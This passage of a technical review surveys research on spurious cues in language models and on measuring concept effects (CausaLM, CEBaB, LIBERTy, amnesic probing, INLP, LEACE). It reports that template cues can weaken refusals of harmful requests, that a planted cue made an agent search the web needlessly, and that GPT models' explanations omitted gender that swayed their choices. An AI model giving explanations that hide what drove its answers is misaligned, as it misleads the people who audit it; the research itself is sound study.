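That antonym example is also flawed because lacking a detachment from something means being connected to it, so the sentence still roughly supports the answer "France". Other antonym prompts do reverse the meaning, such as one in which the first thing "rarely connects to" the second.

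The neutral wording also makes the cross-domain errors harder to interpret. A sentence stating only that Paris is associated with something doesn't specify whether the answer should be a country, a continent or a river. In training, only the template indicated which was wanted. When the 7B model received a sentence about Catalonia in the template for what kind of thing something is, it answered "province" instead of the expected "Spain". The test counts this as an error, but it is a reasonable response given what the template had meant in training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a template can determine which fact a model gives, but weaker evidence that the template overrides a clear meaning, because few of the prompts had a clear meaning.

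### Templates in ordinary instruction data

Developers do not usually give each kind of fact a single template, so the team also looked for the effect in models that had not trained on the planted data. They used FlanV2, a collection of instructions that inserts examples from many datasets into fixed templates. Its sources include Sentiment140, a set of tweets labeled by sentiment, and E-SNLI, which adds explanations to the NLI dataset SNLI. OLMo-2-7B had trained on both.

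In this test, a template counts as in-domain for an example if the model answers correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain if it does not. The team then replaced words in all the templates with synonyms and tested the model again:

| Model | Sentiment140, in-domain / cross-domain | E-SNLI, in-domain / cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.46 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
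| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 / 0.44 | 0.53 / 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.44 / 0.21 |

On E-SNLI, OLMo-2 and the two GPT-4o models did much worse in the cross-domain condition, while Llama-4-Maverick hardly changed. Shaib and colleagues interpret Llama's results as a sign of memorized answers. But on Sentiment140, Llama fell from 0.67 to 0.22 on antonyms and from 0.83 to 0.56 on disfluent prompts, so no single explanation fits its results on both datasets. All its in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are close to multiples of one sixth, which suggests they come from very few examples.

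The way the test sorts templates could produce a gap even in a model that doesn't rely on syntax. The cross-domain group contains prompts the model has already answered incorrectly. Replacing a few words with synonyms leaves in place most of what made a prompt difficult, such as a confusing question or an unusual list of options, so the model will probably fail again. The drop from 0.85 to 0.48 shows that OLMo-2 is sensitive to how a question is worded. But a fairer test of syntax would assign templates to the two groups without looking at the model's answers.

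Some individual answers do show a model ignoring the meaning of a question. GPT-4o-mini was asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a cheerful tweet and replied that the attitude was positive. It answered the usual question, without the "not", although a person might also have taken that word for a typing error.

Shaib and colleagues call their conclusions about the GPT-4o and Llama models speculative, because nobody outside the companies can confirm whether those models were trained on FlanV2. They also did not test reasoning models, which might detect that a question makes no sense before answering it. They report that reliance on templates can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so it is a safety concern as well as a source of errors.

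The study complicates the claim that models fail to rely on syntax. A model that guesses a sentence's topic from its structure is sensitive to syntax but uses it for the wrong purpose. HANS cannot detect this error because it tests only whether a model uses structure to work out who did what to whom.

### Cues that developers planted by accident

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar cues in post-training data, which developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers assemble this data from many datasets, each with a different purpose. If the prompts in one dataset share a format, the model may learn to associate that format with the behavior the dataset teaches.

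The team studied Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, because its developers had released all the training data. Part of that data trains the model to reject false assumptions. It includes about 250 questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", to which the right response is that Watt did not. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true assumptions in questions of the same format. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not invented it.

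To check that these questions were the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of them. The models rejected fewer true claims when the training data had fewer such questions, or more examples of true inventions and normal answers. Every version still rejected over 90% of the false claims. This is a stronger test than the one on FlanV2 because it changes the training data. The cue could be the structure of the question, the word "invent", or both.

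The training data also contained cues in vocabulary and layout. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one dataset of programming tasks, and Tülu 3 sometimes responded to formal language with unrequested code. Another group of tasks used a distinctive layout and asked for one-word answers. When the team put 1,500 logic questions into that layout without asking for short answers, Tülu 3's responses were 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had not trained on Tülu 3's data, changed little on the same questions. This suggests that the layout did not simply make the questions harder.

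Larger models and later stages of training did not remove these habits. The 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tülu 3 all learned the three cues compared across sizes. Reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, but they generally persisted.

Leading models from late 2025 had similar problems. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It rejected the true sum in all 20 attempts when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and in none when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The model evidently knew the sum, so something in the wording triggered the rejection. But the team found no clear pattern in the wordings that triggered it and did not trace the behavior to particular training examples. The system prompts in Anthropic's own products, which describe how Claude should behave, made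 failures of this general kind much less common but did not eliminate them.

### Cues that affect what an agent does

A shortcut can also change a model's actions without changing its final answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to use two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 math problems, which usually benefit from code. The team added a cue to every factual question, such as a label resembling a web index reference. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right.

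They then gave the model math problems with and without the cue and measured

P(search | problem with cue) − P(search | same problem without cue).

Because only the cue differs, any change in how often the model searches is caused by the cue. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the web label raised the share of problems on which the model searched from 0.9% to 40.1%. Checking only the answers would have missed this shortcut almost entirely, because accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it. The model could ignore the search results and still solve the problem.

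The team used another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, to vary how reliable the cue was in training. The effect on DeepMath, a harder set of math problems, was as follows:

| Share of training examples with the cue that were factual questions | Increase in searches (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

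The shortcut persisted when 20% of the examples contradicted it, whereas in MSGS 1% was enough to make most models favor grammar. The percentages are not directly comparable because the MSGS figure is a share of all the training data. Yang and colleagues do not know whether the threshold between 70% and 80% applies to other cues or longer training.

The meaning of the cue also mattered. Labels that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, raised searches on the factual questions by at most 3.5 points. On the math problems, neither programming labels nor search labels led to unnecessary use of Python. Yang and colleagues attribute the math result to the model's competence, which improved steadily on factual questions during training but hardly at all on math. The model may therefore not have learned a habit of using Python that a cue could trigger. If so, models could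 become more vulnerable to such cues as they get better at using tools. However, the evidence comes from one model and two kinds of task, and the tasks differ in other ways besides how well the model learned them.

Models do not always come to rely on a planted cue, even a reliable one. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared cues that held in 10% and 90% of the training data, on tasks in math, following instructions and answering questions about documents. Models often, but not always, did worse with the more reliable cue. Training on preferences between answers sometimes made models relatively robust in math, while training on example answers worked better in complex tasks with a lot of context.

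## Measuring the effect of gender and race by making a model forget them

Swapping names does not change everything in a text that conveys gender, and some concepts, such as the topic of a review, cannot be changed without rewriting the whole text. In CausaLM, Feder and colleagues therefore changed the model's representation of the text rather than the text itself. They trained a second copy of BERT so that its representations held as little information about gender as possible. They then built one classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered copy, and took the difference between their predictions as the effect of gender.

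### Training BERT to forget a concept

The method starts with a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. Feder and colleagues classified sentences by the mood they express, and assumed this graph:

gender, race, emotion, place → text → representation → predicted mood

The graph also allows for an unknown cause that links gender and race. If most of the women in a dataset belonged to one racial group, for example, removing information about gender could also remove information about race. The researchers therefore choose gender as the treated concept, whose effect they want to measure, and race as the control concept, which the model should keep.

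Next, they continue BERT's pretraining on the new sentences. BERT still learns to predict hidden words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. The team adds two small classifiers that read BERT's representations, one to predict race and one to predict gender. The combined loss is

L = L(hidden words) + L(next sentence) + L(race) − λ L(gender).

Because of the minus sign, training adjusts BERT's parameters to increase the gender classifier's loss, while adjusting the classifier's own parameters to reduce it. This is called adversarial training, and λ sets how strongly it affects BERT. If it works, the gender classifier's accuracy falls close to chance while the race classifier still performs well.

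Finally, the team trains one mood classifier on the original representations and another on the altered ones, and compares their predictions for each test sentence. The method needs labels for gender and race, but no counterfactual texts.

To check that BERT had forgotten the right concept, the team trained new classifiers on the altered representations. Their accuracy on gender was only slightly above chance, though race was harder to remove. Accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. But a classifier's failure to detect a concept doesn't prove it is gone. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) cites earlier evidence that adversarial training does not remove a concept completely.

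### Three measures of an effect

In the earlier example about names and sadness, the 0.01 change in the average score is an average treatment effect (ATE), the standard measure in causal research. A mood classifier, however, gives a probability for each of several moods. The causal concept effect (CaCE) adds up the sizes of the changes in all of them. If z_k is the probability of mood k, and C is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent,

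CaCE = Σ_k | E[z_k | do(C = 1)] − E[z_k | do(C = 0)] |.

Feder and colleagues give an example with three classes. The classifier's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the original text and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for the counterfactual, so the effect is

|0.7 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6.

Probabilities add up to 1, so when one class gains probability, the others together lose the same amount. An effect of 0.6 therefore means that 30 percentage points of probability moved between classes. The largest possible effect is 2.

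CausaLM's own measure is the textual representation-based average treatment effect (TReATE). It replaces the counterfactual text with the altered representation:

TReATE = Σ_k | E[z_k(φ(X))] − E[z′_k(φ′(X))] |

Here φ(X) is the original representation of text X, φ′(X) is the one without the concept, and z and z′ are the outputs of the two classifiers.

Feder and colleagues calculate effects from data by adding up the sizes of the changes for each text before averaging over texts. This gives a different result from comparing average predictions if the effects go in opposite directions. For example, swapping the gender might move 5 points of probability toward joy in half of the sentences and 5 points away from it in the other half. The effect on each sentence is then 0.1, so the average effect is also 0.1, but the average prediction does not change.

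### Results with planted correlations

The team needed data for which they could calculate the true effect. They started with the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which has 8,640 short sentences built from 11 templates with slots for a person and an emotion. They expanded it to 33,738 longer sentences from 42 templates and added ambiguous emotion words so that a classifier could not just memorize which word goes with which mood. For a sentence such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", the gender counterfactual replaces "Sara" with "Dan" and "she" with "he". The race counterfactual replaces "Sara" with "Nia", a name from the corpus's list of African-American names.

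For each concept there are three versions of the data. In the Balanced version, names are unrelated to mood. In the Gentle and Aggressive versions, the team assigned names so that gender or race partly predicted the mood. The table gives the correlation between concept and label, the true effect from swapping the concept in the text, and three estimates:

| Concept and version | Correlation | True effect | CausaLM | Comparing averages | INLP |
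|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Balanced | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender, Gentle | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender, Aggressive | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, Balanced | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race, Gentle | 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race, Aggressive | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

The largest true effects come from correlations that the team added to the training data. For example, the effect of race rose from 0.014 to 0.345 when race became a useful cue. These effects therefore show how readily a classifier picks up a bias from its training data, not how biased BERT was to begin with.

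Unlike the planted effects, the effect of gender in the Balanced data was already there. Feder and colleagues conclude that the original BERT contains information about gender that affects later classifications. The effect of 0.086 means that swapping gender shifts about 4 percentage points of probability, six times as much as swapping race. Part of the difference may come from the test, since swapping gender changes pronouns as well as the name, while swapping race changes only the name.

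### How good are the estimates?

CausaLM's estimates for gender and race are all within 0.04 of the true effect, but their relative error is much larger when the effect is small. The estimate for race in the Balanced data is about three times too high. From the Balanced to the Gentle version, the estimate for race decreases slightly, while the true effect nearly doubles. A researcher could use the method to detect a strong reliance on race, but not to show that a classifier hardly uses race.

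One likely reason is that the method compares two separately trained classifiers. They will disagree a little even if the concept has no effect, and these disagreements cannot cancel out because the measure counts only their size.

The method also removes gender, while the true effect comes from switching it. Without information about gender, a classifier's prediction will probably lie somewhere between its predictions for a man and for a woman. If it lies halfway, removing gender changes the output half as much as switching it does. In the Aggressive data, switching gender had an effect of 0.210, so a perfect estimate of the effect of removing it would be about 0.105. CausaLM's estimate was 0.241, and its closeness to 0.210 may therefore be partly a coincidence. Feder and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between removing and switching as a limitation.

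Their experiment on adjectives has no such mismatch, as the counterfactual deletes every adjective from a product or movie review. The true effects on a sentiment classifier were 0.397, 0.376 and 0.634 in the three versions, and CausaLM's estimates were 0.385, 0.351 and 0.603. This is stronger evidence that the method can work. But deleting adjectives can make a sentence ungrammatical, so the true effects may include the classifier's response to bad grammar.

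Comparing the two groups' average outputs underestimated the effect in every gender experiment, but confounding is not the only explanation. In the Balanced data, gender is nearly unrelated to the label, yet the comparison gave 0.020 when the true effect was 0.086. Opposite effects cancel out in the comparison but not in the true effect, so the two numbers would differ even without a confounder.

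INLP, which removes the information that linear classifiers can use to detect a concept, gave estimates that were far too high. Feder and colleagues suggest that it also removed information about other concepts, because it has no control concept to protect. They used INLP's default classification algorithm, so some of the difference may come from the kind of classifier.

### Accuracy when the planted correlation disappears

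Forgetting a concept can also make a classifier more accurate on new data. Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on the Aggressive data and tested them on the Balanced data, where the planted cue no longer helped:

| Concept | Original BERT | More pretraining, no forgetting | More pretraining with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.1% |
| Race | 92.2% | 91.9% | 97.0% |
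| Adjectives | 75.0% | 74.4% | 79.3% |
| Topic | 58.4% | 56.4% | 74.2% |

The middle column rules out the possibility that BERT improved only because it saw more of the same text. Forgetting gender reduced the error rate from 7.6% to 2.9%, so gender had caused many of the original errors. But the team knew which cue they had planted and had a label for it in every sentence. Developers who don't know which cue a model follows cannot use the method in this way.

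### The result depends on the graph

On real text, CausaLM's estimates depend on an assumed causal graph, as did the estimates of how word counts affect factual answers. Feder and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses doctors' notes to decide whether a patient should stay in hospital. A patient's depression influences the doctor's recommendation, which shapes the note. Removing all information about depression also removes some information about the recommendation, because depression helped cause it. The estimate then combines the direct effect of depression with its effect through the recommendation. If depression is the recommendation's only cause, the two effects cannot be separated.

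The choice of control concepts can also change the estimate. One experiment measured the effect of a movie-related topic on the sentiment classifier. Adding a second control topic lowered the estimate from 0.207 to 0.190 in the Balanced data and left it almost unchanged, at about 0.61, in the Aggressive data. These estimates can't be checked against the true effect, because nobody can remove the topic from a movie review and keep the rest. But the estimate was highest for movie reviews and lower for electronics reviews, as one would expect.

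### A test with human edits

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) tested CausaLM and other methods on more natural text. They took 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowd workers to change one aspect of each (the food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep everything else the same. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The originals and edited versions total 15,089 texts. Five people gave each text one to five stars and labeled the opinion it expressed of each aspect. In 99% of cases, the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

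A method for explaining a classifier must use only the original review to predict how much the edit changes the classifier's output. Its error is the average distance between the predicted and actual effects.

People's ratings also provide a standard for judging a classifier's effects. Changing the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average and a BERT classifier's predictions by 1.90. The same change in service raised them by 0.98 and 1.42. Abraham and colleagues consider the classifier's effects well aligned with the human ones, but the effect of service was about 45% larger for BERT than for people. None of this is social bias, because a reviewer's opinion of the food should affect the rating. The benchmark tests whether methods can measure an effect, desirable or not.

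CausaLM and most of the other methods did worse than a simple baseline. To predict the effect of bad food, the baseline finds another real review with bad food and the same opinions of the other aspects, then compares the classifier's outputs for the two reviews. INLP matched the best result on one of the three error measures, which compares the direction of the effect but not its size.

The comparison puts CausaLM at a disadvantage, because the method can only estimate what happens when an aspect is missing. Its estimate is the same whether the edit makes the food better, worse or unmentioned, while the baseline takes the specific change into account. This limitation also makes CausaLM less useful in practice. Abraham and colleagues suggest that methods do better when they use the original classifier directly, as INLP and the baseline do, instead of training a new one.

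### Replacing a concept instead of removing it

Lemberger and Saillenfest address the problem of removal by replacing one value of a concept with another. They split a representation into a part from which a linear classifier can read the concept, x∥, and the rest, x⊥. To turn a text about a woman into one about a man, they leave x⊥ alone and calculate a new value for the other part:

new x∥ = W x⊥ + b.

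They find W and b by fitting this equation to texts about men, so the new representation should resemble those of real texts about men with similar content. The method can also handle concepts with more than two values and leaves the classifier unchanged, but it cannot change information that a linear classifier cannot read.

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, instead trained a second model, the proxy, to match the classifier's output on ordinary reviews and to predict what the classifier would output if one aspect of a review were different. In the simpler version, the proxy receives the original review plus a marker for the change, such as "food becomes negative", and is trained to predict the classifier's output on a version of the review that a crowd worker edited to make that change.

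The other version reserves part of the proxy's hidden representation for each aspect instead of using a marker. To simulate bad food, the team replaces the food part with the food part from the representation of another review, one that complains about the food. The proxy can predict the right output only if it stores the relevant information about the food in that part.

Both versions had smaller errors than every method in the original CEBaB tests. For the BERT classifier, the error fell from 0.74 to 0.45. When the team used pairs of matching reviews instead of human edits, the marker version still lowered the error to 0.63. Giving the same human edits to an older method lowered its error only from 0.74 to 0.73, so the extra data alone did not explain the improvement.

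The proxies also rated reviews about as accurately as the original classifiers, so Wu and colleagues propose using a proxy in place of the classifier. This avoids the problem that a proxy's explanation of another model is only a prediction about it. But someone still has to supply the pairs of texts, and a proxy trained on four aspects of restaurants cannot measure the effect of a fifth.

Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to write the edited reviews, and then ran the original classifier on them. This method was nearly as accurate as the proxies when the prompt contained examples written by human editors. For a classifier based on GPT-2, the error was 0.43 with GPT-3's edits and 0.41 with the second kind of proxy. When Feder and colleagues designed CausaLM, one of their main reasons for editing representations was that editing text automatically seemed too difficult.

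Edits to representations can also have side effects. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, studied models that write text, which choose each word partly at random. If an edited model writes a different sentence, the change may come from the edit or from chance. The team treated each choice as

next word = the word with the highest (score + random noise).

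They worked out noise values that could have produced the original sentence, then used the same values in the edited model, so any difference in the text had to come from the edit. In GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, edits meant to change only gender also changed unrelated parts of the text. An effect measured with such an edit may therefore include more than the effect of gender.

### Effects in large models, and what the models leave out of their explanations

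CausaLM requires access to a model's internal settings, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not provide for their leading models. Researchers can still edit the prompt and compare the answers. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, did this to check whether models' explanations mention the concepts that affect their answers.

In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74 of 100 trials. After the team swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. In its explanations, it cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

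For their main tests, the team had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions with one concept changed or removed. They measured a concept's effect by how far it shifted the probabilities of the possible answers:

effect = average over changes of Σ_y P(y | changed question) log [P(y | changed question) / P(y | original question)]

Here y is an answer. The effect is zero if the probabilities stay the same. The team then counted how often the explanations mentioned each concept, and scored the explanations' honesty, which they call faithfulness, by the correlation between effects and mentions. On 30 questions adapted from BBQ, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. With so few questions, the margins of error overlap widely, so the order could be due to chance.

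A large effect from a social trait did not always indicate a stereotype. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was incompetent. Wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, by far the largest of any concept in the question. GPT-4o almost always answered that the text did not say, but when the team removed the information about wealth, the model often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth seems to have made the model more cautious, probably because of its safety training. In its explanations, GPT-4o cited the ambiguity of the question and never mentioned wealth.

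On the same question, by contrast, GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when the text described him as rich. This is social bias, but in the opposite direction to the usual stereotype. Measuring only the size of an effect does not show whether a model is being cautious or prejudiced, or which group it is prejudiced against.

### A benchmark with invented causes

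In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which they specified the causes themselves. It has three sets of texts, each with its own task: rating job applicants from personal statements, identifying diseases from patients' descriptions, and predicting whether a nurse will experience violence at work. For each set, they wrote equations for how at least eight concepts influence one another. GPT-4o then turned the concepts' values into a text of about 300 words, following a template and a description of the writer.

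To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and writer. They also turn off the randomness in GPT-4o's word choice, so that the two texts differ only because of the change.

They tested eight methods on five models. The best was again matching, which looks for similar real examples, here using the representations of a model fine-tuned for the task. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and it correctly identified which of two changes had the larger effect on an output 74% of the time. Having a language model edit the text gave an error of 0.55 and identified the larger effect 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. On CEBaB, by contrast, edits by language models had done better than matching.

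Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB favors language models because they edit reviews much as crowd workers do. But LIBERTy may be unfair to language models. A model asked to change an applicant's race is not given the equations that determine how race influences education in LIBERTy's invented world. This partly explains its low score, which does not show that its edits are a poor way to test the effect of race alone.

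The benchmark also measures how strongly each model responds to race, gender and age. The table gives the average sum of the changes in a model's probabilities, along with the effects built into the data:

| | Applicants: race | Applicants: gender | Violence: race | Violence: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.715 | 0.432 | 0.350 | 1.192 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, fine-tuned | 0.522 | 0.361 | 0.691 | 1.314 |
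| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.224 | 0.227 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.724 | 0.594 |
| Effect built into the data | 0.636 | 0.369 | 0.484 | 1.271 |

Toker and colleagues note that the two prompted models mostly respond less to these traits, and attribute this to developers' training to reduce bias. The evidence for that explanation is weak. The prompted models never saw the training data for these tasks, so they could not learn the effects built into it. They also responded less than the fine-tuned models to headaches and weakness in the disease task, where developers had no reason to suppress a response. And GPT-4o responded more strongly to race in the violence task than any other model.

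These figures do not measure social bias directly either. In the data on job applicants, gender affects an applicant's quality only through other concepts, such as education and work experience, so changing the gender can also change the qualifications. A model that judged only qualifications would therefore still appear to respond to gender. To find out whether a model treats equally qualified men and women differently, researchers would have to change the gender and keep the qualifications fixed.

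## Erasing grammatical information to see whether a model uses it

Amnesic probing removes grammatical information from a model's representations without retraining the model, whereas CausaLM measures a concept's effect by training a second copy of the model to forget it. If the model uses the removed information to predict words, its predictions should get worse. Elazar and colleagues tested BERT this way using iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the same method that greatly overestimated the effects of gender and race in CausaLM's tests.

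### Projecting a property out

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, designed INLP to remove traits such as gender, but it works for any property that has labels. The first step is to train a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a representation by a weight and adds up the results. INLP then subtracts from every representation the part that the probe uses:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

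Here x is the representation, w is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. This subtraction is called a projection, and it removes the direction w.

Suppose that a model describes each word with only two numbers. One noun has the representation (3, 1) and one verb has (−3, 1). A probe trained on many such words has the weights (2, 1), and calls a word a noun if its score is positive. It gives the noun 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 and the verb −5. Since w·w = 5, the projection gives

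noun: (3, 1) − (7/5)(2, 1) = (0.2, −0.4)

verb: (−3, 1) − (−5/5)(2, 1) = (−1, 2)

Both words now score 0, so this probe can no longer distinguish them. But a new probe with the weights (1, −2) would give the noun 1 and the verb −5. INLP therefore trains another probe on the new representations, projects again, and repeats until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. In this example, the second projection turns both words into (0, 0), which removes the part of speech along with all other information in the representations.

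INLP removes directions in rounds until linear probes fail, so it also removes any redundant copies of a property that a linear probe can detect. When there are more than two labels, each round removes one direction per label. BERT's representations have 768 dimensions, so INLP can remove many directions before nothing is left.

### Two controls

Damaging a representation in almost any way can make predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If this worsens predictions as much as removing the property does, they don't count the result as evidence that the model uses the property.

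The other control tests whether INLP removed more than the property. The team attached the correct label, encoded as 32 numbers, to each edited representation and retrained the step that predicts the word. If accuracy recovers, the label makes up for what INLP removed. The test is lenient because the retrained step can learn to use a label that the original model did not use. Retraining also helps by itself. When the team attached labels to unedited representations, accuracy rose 3 to 4 points above BERT's original score.

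### Results on BERT

The team removed six properties of words from BERT's last layer. One is the dependency label, which is a role such as subject or object. Two are parts of speech, a coarse version with 12 broad categories and a fine version that divides these into 45. The other three are whether a word is part of a name, whether it starts a phrase, and whether it ends one.

In the first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any removal:

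| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50% | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Names | 93.53% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of phrase | 85.12% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
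| End of phrase | 83.09% | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% |

Attaching the correct labels restored accuracy to 93–97% for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 74%. INLP had evidently removed other useful information along with the dependency labels.

In a second experiment, BERT had to predict hidden words, as in pretraining. Removing information about coarse part of speech lowered its accuracy far more on some kinds of words than on others. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT often replaced small grammatical words with nouns, verbs or adjectives, in one case predicting "rotate" instead of "and". The part of speech therefore seems to help BERT recognize that a gap needs a grammatical word, while other information, such as the topic, matters more for predicting which noun fits.

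### Does BERT ignore syntax?

Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels, parts of speech and names are all important for word prediction. Only phrase boundaries had no apparent effect. Tucker and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that models do not base their answers on syntax.

However, the evidence that BERT uses dependency labels is weak. INLP removed 738 directions from a space with 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions did almost as much damage. With the word hidden, accuracy fell from 56.98% to 4.67% whether INLP or random directions were removed. By the team's own criterion, this is no evidence that BERT uses the labels. INLP removed 820 directions in that test, which can exceed the number of dimensions because each round removes 41 directions, one for each label, and these can overlap. Random directions almost never overlap like this,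 so removing 820 of them erases the whole representation. BERT then has to predict the same word every time, and 4.67% is probably how often that word is right.

The results for parts of speech are stronger. With the word hidden, removing fine-grained part-of-speech information reduced accuracy to 6.01%, compared with 24.69% for the random control. Removing coarse-grained information reduced it to 33.28%, compared with 54.55% for the control. But parts of speech are only a small part of syntax. HANS tests whether a model can work out who called whom, and a model can't do that just from knowing that "judge" and "lawyer" are nouns.

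The phrase-boundary result is also limited because it comes from the last layer, where BERT has finished most of its processing. When the team hid the word and removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, starts mattered most in layers 5 and 7, and ends in layer 6. With the word still hidden, removing boundaries from the last layer also lowered accuracy more than the random control did, by 0.6 points for starts and 1.1 for ends. BERT may use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and no longer depend on them at the end.

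Elazar and colleagues also found that probe accuracy did not track importance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero. But the drops in the table are in exactly the same order as the number of directions removed, from 738 for the largest drop to 22 for the smallest. If importance is instead measured as the gap between the effects of removing the property and removing random directions, the correlation rises to about 0.58, though with only six properties that could easily be chance. The phrase boundaries are better evidence for the finding, because a probe could read them with more than 83% accuracy from a layer where removing them did no harm.

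### Removing features that go along with the property

A probe can use features that are only correlated with the property it is trained to predict. Suppose that in the two-number example only the first number encodes whether a word is a noun, and the second encodes whether it is formal. If nouns in the training data tend to be formal, the probe will give the second number some weight, as in the weights (2, 1). The noun and the verb were equally formal, both with a second number of 1, but after the first projection their second numbers were −0.4 and 2. A classifier that used only formality would now classify them differently, even though it had never used the part of speech.

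Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use a feature correlated with a concept even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. It does so because the correlated feature helps on the hardest examples and so puts more distance between the two classes.

They then tested INLP on classifiers that it should not have affected. They trained one to detect whether the second sentence of an MNLI pair contradicts the first, using data where the presence of negation words never varied, so that it could not learn to rely on them. Next, they used INLP to remove information about negation, training it on data in which negation and contradiction were correlated to different degrees. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever there was a correlation, but not when there was none.

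Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the right answer depended on whether a sentence contained a number word, and INLP was used to remove information about the sentence's length. In data where the two features agreed 80% of the time, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after several rounds. By then, changing the length shifted its predictions by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP started.

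Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing will produce false positives. Elazar's team requires the drop in accuracy to exceed the drop from removing random directions. But that control offers little protection against false positives, because removing a feature that the task needs will usually lower accuracy more than removing random directions, whether or not the model uses the property being tested.

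Grammatical properties are hard to remove separately because they overlap with each other and with word identity. The word "the" is always a determiner, so removing its part of speech also removes some information about which word it is. It also nearly always has the same dependency label, so a drop in performance after removing dependency labels may come partly from losing parts of speech. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may not store such properties separately.

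### Erasing with fewer directions

Newer methods remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction for each label, the difference between the average representation of words with that label and the average of all the others. In the two-number example, the noun's average is (3, 1) and the verb's is (−3, 1), so the averages differ only in the first number. Removing that difference turns both words into (0, 1), which erases the part of speech but keeps the formality. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) tested this on word vectors in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the similarities between other words less.

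Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why averages are enough. Under the usual measures of loss, a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average representation:

E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every label i

X is the representation and Z is its class label. If every class has the same average X, a linear classifier cannot use X to predict Z. Replacing each X with its class average cannot increase the classifier's average loss, because the loss is convex. When the averages are equal, this replacement makes every X identical, so nothing remains to tell the classes apart.

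Their method, LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the representations, measured by average squared distance:

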